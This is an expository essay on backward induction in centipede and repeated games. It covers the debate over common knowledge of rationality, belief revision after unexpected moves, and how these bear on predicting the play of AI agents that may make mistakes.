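# Backward induction and equilibrium prediction for AI agents that may err

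## The backward induction prediction and the game used to test it

Backward induction is a method for solving games in which players move one after another and play is certain to end. The solver starts with the last decisions in the game, works out what the player there would choose, treats that choice as fixed, and then does the same for each earlier decision, back to the opening move. Economists and computer scientists use the result both to advise players and to predict how the game will go. The prediction makes the strong assumption that every player chooses well at every point and can count on the others to do so. AI agents give a new reason to examine that assumption, because they make mistakes and some of those mistakes persist. An AI agent here is a program, usually driven by a language model, that chooses moves for itself or for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf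 it acts.

### Nodes, moves and strategies

A finite sequential game has the shape of a tree. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, define it by a set of players, a tree of nodes, a rule that fixes whose turn it is at each node, and a payoff for each player at each end point. The branches leaving a node are the possible moves of the player whose turn it is. Information is perfect when players move one at a time and know every earlier move. Payoffs measure how much a player wants each ending, on a scale that makes averages meaningful, so a player values an even chance of 10 or 0 at 5.

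A strategy names a move for every node at which the player might have to choose, including nodes that the strategy itself avoids. A player who intends to end the game on the first move must still specify what to do on the third. Apt and Simon call this definition "overdefined" and discuss a slimmer notion, the reduced strategy, which drops the moves that a player's own earlier moves rule out. Backward induction needs those extra moves, because an opponent deciding whether to let the game go on has to judge what would happen later, which depends on them. They matter even more when players can err, because a mistake can carry the game to a node that nobody meant to reach.

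### The reference game

A small reference game is enough to show the difficulty. Two players alternate turns. At each node, the player to move can take, which ends the game, or pass, which gives the other player the turn, except at node 4, where passing also ends the game.

| Node | Who moves | Player 1's payoff if the mover takes | Player 2's payoff if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 4 | 1 |
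| 2 | Player 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Pass at node 4 | – | 64 | 16 |

*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the same game in units of ten cents. There are two pots of money, one four times the size of the other. A player who takes gets the larger pot and leaves the smaller one to the other player, and every pass doubles both pots. The first mover can take 40 cents immediately and leave 10 cents, while four passes in a row would give that player $6.40 and the other $1.60.

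The backward solution begins at node 4, where player 2 gets 32 by taking and 16 by passing, so player 2 takes. At node 3, player 1 gets 16 by taking but only 8 by passing, because player 2 would take next, so player 1 takes. At node 2, player 2 gets 8 by taking but only 4 by passing, because player 1 would take next, so player 2 takes. At node 1, player 1 gets 4 by taking but only 2 by passing, for the same reason. Player 1 therefore takes, ending the game after one move with payoffs of 4 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

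If both players had passed at every node, each would have received sixteen times as much. In fact, every possible ending is better for both than (4, 1) once play reaches node 3. But each pass exposes the passer to a loss on the next move. Player 2 could promise at the outset to pass at node 4, but this wouldn't help, because keeping the promise would lower Player 2's payoff by 16 and nothing in the game enforces it.

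Suppose player 1, at node 3, thinks that player 2 will pass at node 4 with probability *q*. Passing is then worth 8(1 − *q*) + 64*q* on average, which exceeds the sure 16 from taking when *q* is greater than 1/7. The threshold is the same at the earlier nodes for a player who would take at the next opportunity, because the payoffs grow at a constant rate. The comparison is 4(1 − *q*) + 32*q* against 8 at node 2, and 2(1 − *q*) + 16*q* against 4 at node 1. Taking is therefore still the better choice for a mover who has a little doubt that the opponent will take next, but passing is better if the mover thinks the chance of a pass is more than about 14 percent.

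Games of this form are called centipede games. Robert Rosenthal introduced them in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), using a longer example in which the first player stops immediately in every Nash equilibrium. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to Ken Binmore, who wrote about a hundred-node version in 1987. Rosenthal offered the game as a reason to distrust the standard prediction, and *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) found that people who play it for money do tend to pass at first.

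### Subgame perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This condition is too weak in sequential games, as another of Rosenthal's examples shows. Player 1 can stop and collect *x* dollars, or let player 2 choose between nothing for both and a million dollars for player 1 with one dollar for player 2. Suppose player 2's strategy is to choose nothing for both. Player 1's best reply is then to stop, for any *x* above zero, and once player 1 stops, player 2 cannot gain by changing strategy. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat that player 2 would have no reason to carry out, since one dollar is better than none.

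Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such cases. A subgame is the part of a game that starts at some node and contains everything that can follow. In a game with perfect information, every node starts a subgame. A set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if the strategies are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965 and explained in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that its purpose was to exclude equilibria that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in unreached subgames.

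In the reference game, Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection predict the same outcome but allow different strategies. Four pairs of pure strategies are Nash equilibria. In all four, player 1 takes at node 1 and player 2 would take at node 2. The choices planned for nodes 3 and 4 can be anything, because play never reaches those nodes and a bad choice there doesn't affect either player's payoff. Only the pair in which both players would take at every node is subgame perfect.

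Apt and Simon prove that backward induction, carried out in every possible way, yields exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of a finite game with perfect information. There is more than one way to carry it out only when payoffs tie. They illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which player 1 proposes to keep some whole percentage of a good and player 2 accepts or rejects the split. If player 2 rejects, both get nothing. If player 1 proposes to keep everything, player 2 gets zero either way and may as well accept as reject. The game therefore has two subgame perfect equilibria, one in which player 1 keeps 100 percent and one in which player 1 keeps 99. In the reference game, no player has the same payoff at two endings, so the solution is unique and indifference cannot explain a departure from it.

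### The same reasoning in repeated games

Backward induction gives the same result in games with a different structure from the centipede, such as a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat for exactly ten rounds, both knowing the number. In each round they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Within a single round, a player therefore gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0).

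The players move simultaneously in each round, so information is not quite perfect, but both know the whole history when a round begins, so each round starts a subgame. In round 10, cooperating cannot affect any later round, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in round 9, where cooperating therefore cannot lead to cooperation in round 10, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have given each of them 30.

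Backward induction requires a known last round because the argument starts from the decision made there. Rosenthal accepted that finite and infinite repetition can differ sharply in theory, but he thought that a firm's early behaviour over a long finite horizon should in fact look much like its behaviour over an infinite one. If he was right, the prediction is least believable at the start of a long game, where it depends on the most steps of reasoning.

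Selten had already built an example around that suspicion in *The chain store paradox* (1978). A chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. In Rosenthal's statement of the payoffs, a competitor who stays out gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the competitor enters, the chain can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or fight, which gives both nothing. In the last town the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it would cooperate, and the competitor, knowing this, enters. Fighting in town 19 therefore can't deter anyone, so the chain would cooperate there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain cooperates every time, for a total of 40.

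Most people sense that the chain could do better by fighting early. If five fights scared off the other fifteen competitors, it would earn 75. Selten also found this strategy appealing. In the abstract of the working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), he wrote that one cannot expect well-informed players to follow the theory, and he linked the problem to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He concluded that explaining human behaviour seemed to require an account of limited rationality.

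### What the players must know about each other

A player is rational here if, at each node, the player chooses a move that maximises expected payoff given the player's beliefs. Knowledge is stronger than belief, since nobody can know something false, and common knowledge is stronger still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which each student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. Each student may not know that the others know this. If somebody announces the delay in front of the whole class, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

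The reference game shows why a single layer of knowledge about rationality is not enough. At node 4, player 2 only has to be rational. At node 3, player 1 has to be rational and know that player 2 is. At node 2, player 2 has to know that player 1 knows this. At node 1, the solution requires player 1 to know that player 2 knows that player 1 knows that player 2 is rational. Each extra node adds a layer, so Binmore's hundred-node version needs ninety-nine. Common knowledge of rationality provides enough layers for any finite game, and Robert Aumann made it the basis of a theorem that justifies backward induction in games without ties.

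Rosenthal doubted that real players have anything so dependable to rely on. He put his million-dollar example to people and asked what sure sum *x* would make them indifferent between stopping and trusting player 2. Even when he assured them that player 2 was very sensible and that both players would stay anonymous, they named a sum below a million. They were allowing for some chance that player 2 would give up a dollar and lose them the million. He suggested several reasons why a later mover might depart from the solution: a plain mistake, a decision that analysing the whole tree isn't worth the effort, uncertainty about the game that the model leaves out, or a different view of what counts as rational. He proposed that players assign probabilities to each other's moves and reason backwards using those.

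He also insisted that the doubt should be about what player 2 will choose, not about what player 2 wants. The same distinction applies to an AI agent acting for a principal, whose interests the agent's payoffs represent. An agent that passes at node 4 has made an error if its principal wanted the 32, but not if it passed because its principal values the other side's gain, since the game then has different payoffs.

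An agent may err for a single move, for several moves or for the whole game. A slip, which game theorists call a tremble, is a single mistaken move that carries no information about the agent's later moves. A lapse is a temporary loss of rationality that can last several moves. A faulty type is an agent that follows a fixed rule for the whole game instead of maximising its payoff. An agent is healthy at a node if it maximises its expected payoff there, whatever it did before.

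These differences affect how much the opponent can earn. Suppose player 1 passes at node 1, and player 2 is healthy. If the pass was a slip and player 1 would otherwise take at node 3, player 2 should take now, for 8 instead of 4. If player 1 is a program that always passes, player 2 should pass and then take at node 4, for 32. After a lapse, the better move depends on how likely the lapse is to last until node 3. Player 2 sees the same pass in all three cases. The question is whether "take at once" is still the right forecast when agents may err in any of these ways, and what to forecast instead where it is not.

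## What common knowledge of rationality does and does not prove

The best-known argument for expecting player 1 to take at once is a theorem in Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). It shows that if the players of a perfect-information game without payoff ties have common knowledge of rationality, they end up at the backward induction outcome. Game theorists and philosophers rarely dispute the proof, which Capretta carried out in the proof checker Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*. But they have argued since 1995 about what common knowledge of rationality means at nodes that nobody expects play to reach. This matters for agents that may err, because an error can bring play to those nodes.

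### The theorem and its proof

Aumann models the players' knowledge using a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies a complete strategy for every player, and therefore what would happen at every node. The states are divided into groups for each player, who can tell which group contains the actual state but not which state in that group it is. A player knows something if it is true in every state of that group. Since the group includes the actual state, anything a player knows is true. Players also know their own strategies, so a player's strategy is the same in every state within any one of that player's groups.

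A player is rational at a node unless they know of another strategy that would give them a higher payoff from that node on. This condition is weak in one respect, because a player who only suspects that another strategy is better still counts as rational. But it applies at every node where the player might have to move, including those they know play will not reach. Aumann calls rationality at all of these nodes substantive rationality.

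Let *R* be the set of states in which all players are rational in this sense, *CKR* the set of states in which *R* is common knowledge, and *I* the set of states in which all players have their backward induction strategies. Apt and Simon write the theorem as *CKR* ⊆ *I*, which means that whenever rationality is common knowledge, all players have their backward induction strategies. Common knowledge of rationality is possible, since it holds in a model with a single state in which everyone has the backward induction strategy.

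A two-state model of the reference game shows why rationality without common knowledge isn't enough. In both states, player 1 would pass at nodes 1 and 3, and player 2 would pass at node 2. At node 4, player 2 would take in state A but mistakenly pass in state B. Only player 2 knows which state is the actual one.

Suppose the actual state is A. Player 2 knows that player 1 will pass at node 3, so player 2's best plan is to pass at node 2 and take at node 4 for 32. Player 1 gets 8 and would have got 16 by taking at node 3, but doesn't know this, because in state B passing brings 64. Both players are therefore rational in state A, and play still runs to node 4. The backward solution fails because player 1 can't rule out the mistake in state B, even though it never happens.

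Common knowledge of rationality rules out states like B. In any state where it holds, each payoff comparison in the backward solution applies, starting at node 4. Player 2 knows that taking at node 4 is better than passing, so a rational player 2 takes there. Player 1 knows that player 2 is rational and will therefore take at node 4, so player 1 takes at node 3. Player 2 knows this and takes at node 2. Player 1 knows that too and takes at node 1.

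The general proof has the same form. It assumes the result for all later nodes and uses common knowledge to conclude that the player to move knows this result. If no payoffs are tied, a player who planned any move other than the backward induction move would then know of a better one.

### The objection from unreached nodes

The step at node 3 assumes that player 1 is rational there and knows that player 2 is rational. But play reaches node 3 only if player 1 passed at node 1 and player 2 passed at node 2, and the theorem's premise implies that neither would pass. If both have passed, it isn't obvious that anyone should still rely on that premise.

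Ken Binmore raised this difficulty in 1987 and later used it against Aumann's theorem. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of a judgement about what would happen after leaving it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality when they choose their response. He concludes that any adequate model of a player must allow for irrational as well as rational behaviour.

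Philip Reny formalized the point in terms of certainty, meaning belief with probability 1. Ben-Porath (1992) reports in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* that Reny proved the players of a four-move centipede game cannot have common certainty of rationality once player 1 has passed. Roughly, if they had it, player 1 would have expected player 2 to take next, and would not have passed.

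Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden argued in 1989 that it is implausible that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would defect in every round. Asheim and Brunnschweiler summarise their case in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (2022). A player might cooperate in an early round to signal a willingness to cooperate later, and the other player might then adopt tit-for-tat for a while, copying the first player's previous move.

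The objection has force because a surprised player can explain the surprise in several ways. Ben-Porath lists three explanations for a pass at the first node, and they carry over to the reference game:

- Player 1 is irrational and equally likely to pass or take at node 3. Passing at node 2 is then worth 18 to player 2 on average, against 8 for taking.
- Player 1 is rational but thinks that player 2 is irrational and equally likely to pass or take at node 4. Player 1 would then pass at node 3, where passing looks worth 36 against 16, so player 2 can pass now and collect 32 at node 4.
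- Player 1 is rational and believes that player 2 is too, but expects player 2 to put the pass down to irrationality and therefore to pass as well. Player 1 would then take at node 3, so player 2 should take at node 2.

Only the last of these supports the backward induction move. Each involves irrationality, either in a player or in what one player believes about another. Ben-Porath thinks it is hard to argue that any one is clearly more plausible than the others.

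### Aumann's reply

According to Binmore, Aumann replies that the theorem covers only what happens when rationality is common knowledge, in which case nobody passes at node 1. The theorem's strategies also list moves for nodes 2 to 4, but on this view those moves do not predict what players would do if play left the backward induction path.

Binmore finds this unsatisfactory. He argues that we cannot tell whether taking is the clever choice without knowing what would follow a pass, because player 1 should pass if player 2 is likely enough to pass too. He prefers to describe the situation with a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 always takes but player 2 would sometimes pass, with probability 1/3 in his three-node game and 1/7 in the reference game. At that probability, player 1 is indifferent between taking at once and passing with a plan to take at node 3, so passing would be just as rational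 as taking.

In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) calls the objection unsound and shows that one can avoid it in centipede games. He drops the requirement that players be rational at unreached nodes. It is enough that players start with common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the nodes that play reaches.

He looks for the last node that play could reach under this premise. Suppose that it is node 4 of the reference game. Player 2 would choose rationally there and take. Player 1 would have known this when passing at node 3, and so would have accepted 8 when 16 was available. That contradicts player 1's rationality at a node that play did reach, so play cannot reach node 4. Now suppose that the last node is node 3. Player 2 would have known when passing at node 2 that player 1 was about to take, and so would have accepted 4 instead of 8. Play therefore cannot reach node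 3 either. The same argument rules out node 2, because player 1 would have given up 4 at node 1 to get 2. The proof includes no claim about what would happen if a player departed from the predicted play.

Aumann's result depends on judging each choice by what the player knows on reaching the node. If he judges it by what the player knew at the start, the conclusion fails, and he gives a three-node example in which both players pass. The result also does not extend to all games of perfect information. It establishes the first move in a centipede game, but it doesn't explain why player 1 should expect a pass to turn out badly, which is what Binmore wanted explained. Binmore later softened his position, arguing in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets knowledge suitably.

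### Stalnaker's counterexample and Halpern's reconciliation

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker went further than Binmore by constructing a model in which the players have common knowledge of substantive rationality, as he understands it, and don't reach the backward induction outcome. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, present it for a game with three nodes, at which Ann, then Bob, then Ann again can stop or continue. Each player gets 2 if Ann stops at the first node, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at the last node, and 3 if nobody stops. Their interests coincide completely, and under backward induction both players always continue.

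In Stalnaker's model, Ann stops immediately. Both players know that she will, and both know that she would continue at her final node if play got that far. But if she continued at the opening node, Bob would have been wrong about her once, and he would no longer rule out her stopping at the final node, which would leave them with nothing. He would then not know that continuing was better than stopping for 1, so it would be rational for him to stop. Ann knows that he would, so she stops first and gets 2 instead of 1. Each player gets 1 less than under backward induction because Bob would allow for a mistake that Ann would never make.

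Under Aumann's definition, Bob is not rational here, because he actually knows that Ann would continue at her final node, and his plan to stop would therefore give him 2 less than continuing. Under Stalnaker's definition, whether Bob is rational depends on what he would know if play had reached his node. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000), Joseph Halpern traced the dispute to this difference and built a model in which both results are true under suitable assumptions.

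Halpern adds to Aumann's model a function that takes a state and a node and returns the nearest state in which play reaches that node. A player is substantively rational if the player's choice at each node is rational in the state the function returns for that node. Pacuit and Roy list three conditions on this function. Play must reach the node in the returned state. If play reaches the node in the original state, the function must return the original state. The players' strategies from the node onwards must be the same in both states.

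Stalnaker's model meets all of these conditions. Halpern adds a condition under which common knowledge of substantive rationality again implies backward induction, as Aumann concluded. A player may consider something possible about later play in the chosen state only if the player already considered it possible in the original state. Bob breaks this condition because Ann's surprising move leads him to consider, for the first time, that she might stop at her final node.

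In the reference game, player 1 takes with or without the no-new-doubts condition, by Aumann's 1998 result, provided that we judge choices by what players know when they reach a node. But without the condition, player 2 may plan to pass at node 2, on the grounds that a player 1 who had passed once might do so again. This plan is consistent with common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense, as long as player 1 does not know about it. If player 1 is an AI agent, its operator may want to know what one accidental pass would lead to. That depends on how player 2's beliefs would change, which the theorem's premise does not specify.

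### Certainty that can turn out to be wrong

A player who knows that an opponent is rational can never find out otherwise. Players usually have only a confident belief, which later events might overturn. Ben-Porath (1997) therefore replaces common knowledge with common certainty, which means that all players are rational, all give probability 1 to the others' being rational, all give probability 1 to that, and so on. He requires this only at the start of the game. If a player then sees a move that had probability zero, the player may adopt any new belief that fits what has happened.

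He proves that, in games where no player has the same payoff at two endings, the outcomes consistent with this assumption are those that survive the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure, which Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg introduced in 1990. The first round of the procedure deletes all weakly dominated strategies, and every later round deletes only strictly dominated ones. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the opponent might do and better against at least one thing. It strictly dominates the other if it does better against everything. The first round reflects caution, because a cautious player does not completely rule out any strategy of the opponent.

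The procedure is easier to run on the reference game if we list only the plans that differ in their possible outcomes. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 takes at node 2 | Player 2 passes, then takes at node 4 | Player 2 always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take at node 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Pass, then take at node 3 | 2, 8 | 16, 4 | 16, 4 |
| Always pass | 2, 8 | 8, 32 | 64, 16 |

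The first round eliminates player 2's plan of always passing, because taking at node 4 does just as well against the first two rows and better against the last, with 32 instead of 16. It eliminates none of player 1's plans, since each row is the best reply to one of the columns.

After the right-hand column is deleted, always passing gives player 1 either 2 or 8. A coin flip between the other two plans gives 3 or 10 on average, which is better in both cases, so the second round deletes always passing. Only the top two rows remain. If player 1 passes at the start, player 2 gets 8 by taking at node 2 but only 4 by waiting until node 4. If player 1 takes immediately, player 2 gets 1 under either plan, so waiting is weakly but not strictly dominated and the procedure stops.

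Three outcomes survive the procedure: player 1 takes at node 1, player 2 takes at node 2, or player 1 takes at node 3. It excludes only the two outcomes in which play reaches node 4. Ben-Porath gets the same result for his four-move centipede game, and he finds that fighting in Selten's chain-store game is also consistent with common certainty of rationality at the start of the game.

The game can end at node 3 without either player making a mistake. Player 2 starts out certain that player 1 will take immediately. When player 1 passes instead, player 2 concludes that player 1 is irrational and has more than a 1/7 chance of passing again, so player 2 passes too. Player 1 predicted this and takes at node 3 for 16, leaving player 2 with 4. Player 1 was rational throughout, and player 2 lost money because they stopped believing that.

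If one deleted weakly dominated strategies in every round, player 2's plan to wait would be deleted next, then player 1's plan to pass, leaving only the backward induction outcome. Apt and Simon prove that this works in any finite game without relevant ties if the deletions follow the order of the backward solution. They also show that a different order can delete the backward induction strategies. But the extra deletion assumes that player 2, after a pass that had probability zero, still expects player 1 to behave rationally at node 3, and common certainty at the start doesn't justify that assumption.

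Ben-Porath adds two assumptions: common certainty that each player gives some positive probability to the others' true strategies and beliefs, and common certainty about which possibilities each player takes seriously. The outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium outcome, so player 1 takes at once in the reference game. In the example above, player 2 violates the first assumption by giving probability zero to what player 1 actually does. Ben-Porath also shows that common certainty of a small chance of a slip at every node restores the backward induction strategies, because a surprised player can then attribute the unexpected move to a slip.

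Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, compare the conflicting results within a single framework and judge common certainty of rationality to be the most natural assumption. Their second reason for favouring the Dekel-Fudenberg solution, which they call rationalizability with caution, is that its predictions remain safe if the players are only almost certain about the game they are playing. To be safe, a prediction must not exclude any outcome that the same method would allow once that slight doubt was included in the model. The Dekel-Fudenberg solution is the tightest refinement of the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies that passes this test, while backward induction is tighter but fails it.

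### Players who move only once

The example's mistaken inference is from player 1's move at node 1 to player 1's move at node 3. Asheim and Brunnschweiler point out that this inference requires a player who moves more than once. A player who departs from backward induction may be prone to do so again, but the departure is not obviously evidence about the other players.

The ordinary Dekel-Fudenberg procedure does not reflect this. Suppose four different agents move at the four nodes of the reference game, with payoffs that alternate as before. The agent at node 2 may still believe that the agents at nodes 1 and 3 tend to err together, and so may pass after the agent at node 1 passes. Asheim and Brunnschweiler show that the procedure permits such departures in a three-player centipede game in which each player moves once.

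They therefore define an independent version of the procedure, in which a player's beliefs about different opponents must be statistically independent. With four separate agents, the first round deletes passing at node 4, so the agent at node 3 has to take. A pass at node 1 is no evidence about the agent at node 3, so the agent at node 2 has to take as well, and so does the agent at node 1. They prove that this happens in every perfect-information game without relevant ties in which each player moves once. With two players who each move more than once, a pass can survive. In their example, player 2 is willing to continue after a surprise if the chance that player 1 will depart again is at least 1/3, compared with 1/7 in the reference game.

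Whether people reason this way is an open question. Asheim and Brunnschweiler know of no laboratory experiment that compares the two kinds of game, and they suggest running one. They cite a 2018 study by Martin Dufwenberg and Matt Van Essen in which backward induction sometimes failed even though each player moved only once, possibly just because the players doubted each other's rationality. For AI agents, the independence assumption would be hard to defend if the separate movers were copies of one program.

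### When an agent may err

Aumann says that even in a probabilistic version of his theorem, knowledge must mean absolute certainty, and belief with probability 1 is not enough. If an AI agent has any chance of making a mistake, even one in a billion, then there is a possible state in which it errs. Nobody can know beforehand that this state is not the actual one, so rationality is not common knowledge.

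The theorem's premise is false for such agents, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and their choice to pass or take at node 1 neither refutes nor confirms it. Binmore objects to leaving matters there, because he sees no need for a sharp break between perfect common knowledge and a slight relaxation of it, or for theorists to protect their results by declaring them irrelevant to how real people behave.

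His point holds in the reference game, since the 1/7 threshold leaves room for a little doubt. But whether player 1's doubt should stay below 1/7 depends on what player 2 would infer from a pass. Player 2 might always expect rational play from the current node on, or might keep believing player 1 is rational as long as some rational plan could explain the pass. Or player 2 might conclude that player 1 is faulty and will pass again.

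## What to believe after an unexpected move

If player 2 was certain that player 1 would take at node 1 of the reference game, and player 1 passes instead, player 2 must revise some belief before choosing. Taking is still better for player 2 unless the chance that player 1 passes again at node 3 is above 1/7, so player 2 needs a way to estimate that chance from the first pass.

*Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) compares two methods game theorists have developed for revising beliefs after an unexpected move. In backward induction reasoning, players take past moves for granted and think only about what the other players will do and believe from now on. In forward induction reasoning, they look for a plausible reason behind the past moves and use it to predict the next ones.

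### Rationality at later nodes only

Common knowledge of rationality covers every node, including those already passed, but the backward solution requires less. When player 2 compares 8 with 4 at node 2, the comparison depends on how player 1 will choose at node 3, not on whether player 1 chose well at node 1. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, therefore define a weaker condition, forward knowledge of rationality. The player at the last node must be rational. The player at each earlier node must be rational and know that the condition holds at every later node, but doesn't need to know whether earlier moves were rational.

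A model with two possible states, similar to one of theirs, shows how forward knowledge of rationality differs from common knowledge of rationality. In both states, the players would take at nodes 2, 3 and 4. At node 1, player 1 takes in state A but mistakenly passes in state B, and player 2 can't tell beforehand which state is actual. In state A, rationality is not common knowledge, because player 2 can't rule out the mistake, but forward knowledge of rationality still holds, and player 1 takes. In state B, player 1 passes by mistake, but player 2 still knows what would happen at nodes 3 and 4, and so takes at node 2.

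Balkenborg and Winter prove that forward knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. They also prove that no weaker condition on the players' rationality and knowledge is enough to guarantee backward induction in every game with the same order of moves. If player 1 passes at node 1, either player 1 chose irrationally or did not know that forward knowledge of rationality held for the later movers.

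Their model has two limitations when agents may err. It treats the mover at each node as a separate player, so it doesn't address what player 1's mistake at node 1 implies about player 1 at node 3. It still requires knowledge, which any chance of a later error rules out.

Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep 'hoping' for rationality*, replace part of that knowledge with belief. They model a play of the game as a series of public announcements. Whenever play reaches a node, everyone learns this and revises their beliefs. A belief is stable if it survives all these revisions. They show that backward induction follows if the players are rational and have common knowledge that everyone stably believes everyone is rational. The players need not know that this belief is true.

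Baltag and colleagues let the meaning of "rational" change as the game proceeds, so player 2 can consistently believe that player 1 is rational even after seeing player 1 act irrationally. Before node 1, the word covers the choice that player 1 is about to make there. Once player 1 has passed, that choice is no longer open, and the word concerns whether player 1 will choose well at node 3. An agent can therefore be irrational at one point and rational afterwards.

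### Backward dominance in the reference game

Under common belief in future rationality (Perea 2014, *Belief in the opponents' future rationality*), players always believe that their opponents will choose rationally now and later, that their opponents believe the same about others, and so on. They hold these beliefs even at nodes that only an irrational move could have reached.

He also provides a procedure, backward dominance, for finding the strategies that this condition allows. The procedure gives each node a table of only the plans that could have led play to that node. If a plan is strictly dominated for the player who moves at a node, the procedure deletes it from that node's table and from the tables of all earlier nodes, but not from those of later nodes. It then repeats the comparison with the remaining plans.

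In the reference game, the procedure takes four rounds. The payoffs are for the player whose plan the procedure deletes, with the payoff from the deleted plan first and the payoff from the better alternative second.

| Round | Deciding node | Plan deleted | Payoffs compared | Deleted at nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Player 2 always passes | 16 and 32 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Player 1 always passes | 8 and 16 | 1, 2, 3 |
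| 3 | 2 | Player 2 passes, then takes at node 4 | 4 and 8 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1 | Player 1 passes, then takes at node 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 |

At every node, the only plan left to the mover is to take. The procedure therefore gives the full backward induction strategies, including the moves at nodes that play should never reach.

The Dekel-Fudenberg procedure stopped before round 3 because its single table still contained the row in which player 1 takes immediately, and player 2's plans tie in that row. At node 2, player 2 has seen that player 1 did not take, so the table for node 2 omits that row and player 2 only has to compare 4 with 8.

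Round 4 shows why an irrational move doesn't invalidate the solution. Passing and then taking at node 3 is a bad plan at node 1, so the procedure deletes it there but keeps it in the table for node 2, where player 2 needs it to explain why player 1 passed. Player 2 can think that player 1 should have taken at node 1 and still expect player 1 to take at node 3.

Perea shows that common belief in future rationality yields exactly the backward induction strategies in every perfect-information game where a player's different choices always give that player different payoffs. Deleting dominated plans in a different order does not change the result.

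Bonanno (2014), in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, reaches a similar conclusion without using strategies. His model contains only the moves players actually make and the beliefs they hold when their turn comes. Each mover must be rational, believe that later movers will be rational, believe that they will believe this of the players after them, and so on. Any play that meets this condition ends at an outcome given by his generalised version of backward induction. The condition allows the beliefs to be false, and the approach avoids the dispute over what Aumann's theorem assumes about nodes that play never reaches.

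### Separating a player's plan from the move

To treat the pass as a mistake, player 2 must believe that player 1 intended a different move. Most formal models cannot represent this, because they assume that players know what they will do. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) defines a player's plan as the player's beliefs about their own behaviour, so what the player actually does may differ from the plan.

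Their result uses three assumptions. Optimal planning means players work out their best plan by reasoning back from the end, given what they expect of the others. Consistency means players do what they planned. Belief in continuation consistency means players believe at every node that the others will carry out their plans from there on, whether or not they did so earlier.

Suppose everyone plans optimally and has belief in continuation consistency, and everyone believes this about everyone else at every node, to every level. Battigalli and De Vito prove that in a perfect-information game without relevant ties, all players then have the backward induction plans. If they are also consistent, they carry out those plans. These shared beliefs are about how the others think, and no move can disprove them. After the pass, player 2 can still believe that player 1 planned to take at node 1, failed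 to do so, and will follow the plan at node 3. In a software agent, the same distinction between plan and action could separate the move its planning selected from the move it sent.

But *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta, 2024) argues that backward induction reasoning, without further equilibrium assumptions, leaves open whether a surprising move was a mistake or a deliberate choice. The paper's solution concept, backwards rationalizability, restricts only what players expect from the current point on. Player 2 may suspect that player 1 passed deliberately, as long as player 2 also expects player 1's remaining moves to be rational in the game that is left. In the reference game, player 2 expects player 1 to take at node 3 whether the pass was deliberate or a mistake, because taking is the only rational move there. In games where several continuations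 are rational, a surprised player may switch from expecting one to expecting another.

The concept also covers games in which players have private information about their payoffs. After a surprising move in such a game, the observer may conclude anything about the mover's payoffs. Catonini and Penta prove that the forecast for the rest of a game depends only on the rest of the game, so one can still calculate it from the end backwards. This is convenient for anyone who has to predict what happens after an agent's error, because the calculation ignores past errors, though whether it should ignore them depends on the agent.

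### Treating the move as part of a plan

Forward induction instead presumes that people usually act deliberately. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) expresses this through strong belief, which it compares to a working hypothesis. A player strongly believes something if they believe it at the start and keep believing it until the evidence contradicts it. A player who strongly believes that an opponent is rational therefore keeps treating the opponent as rational as long as some rational plan could explain the opponent's moves.

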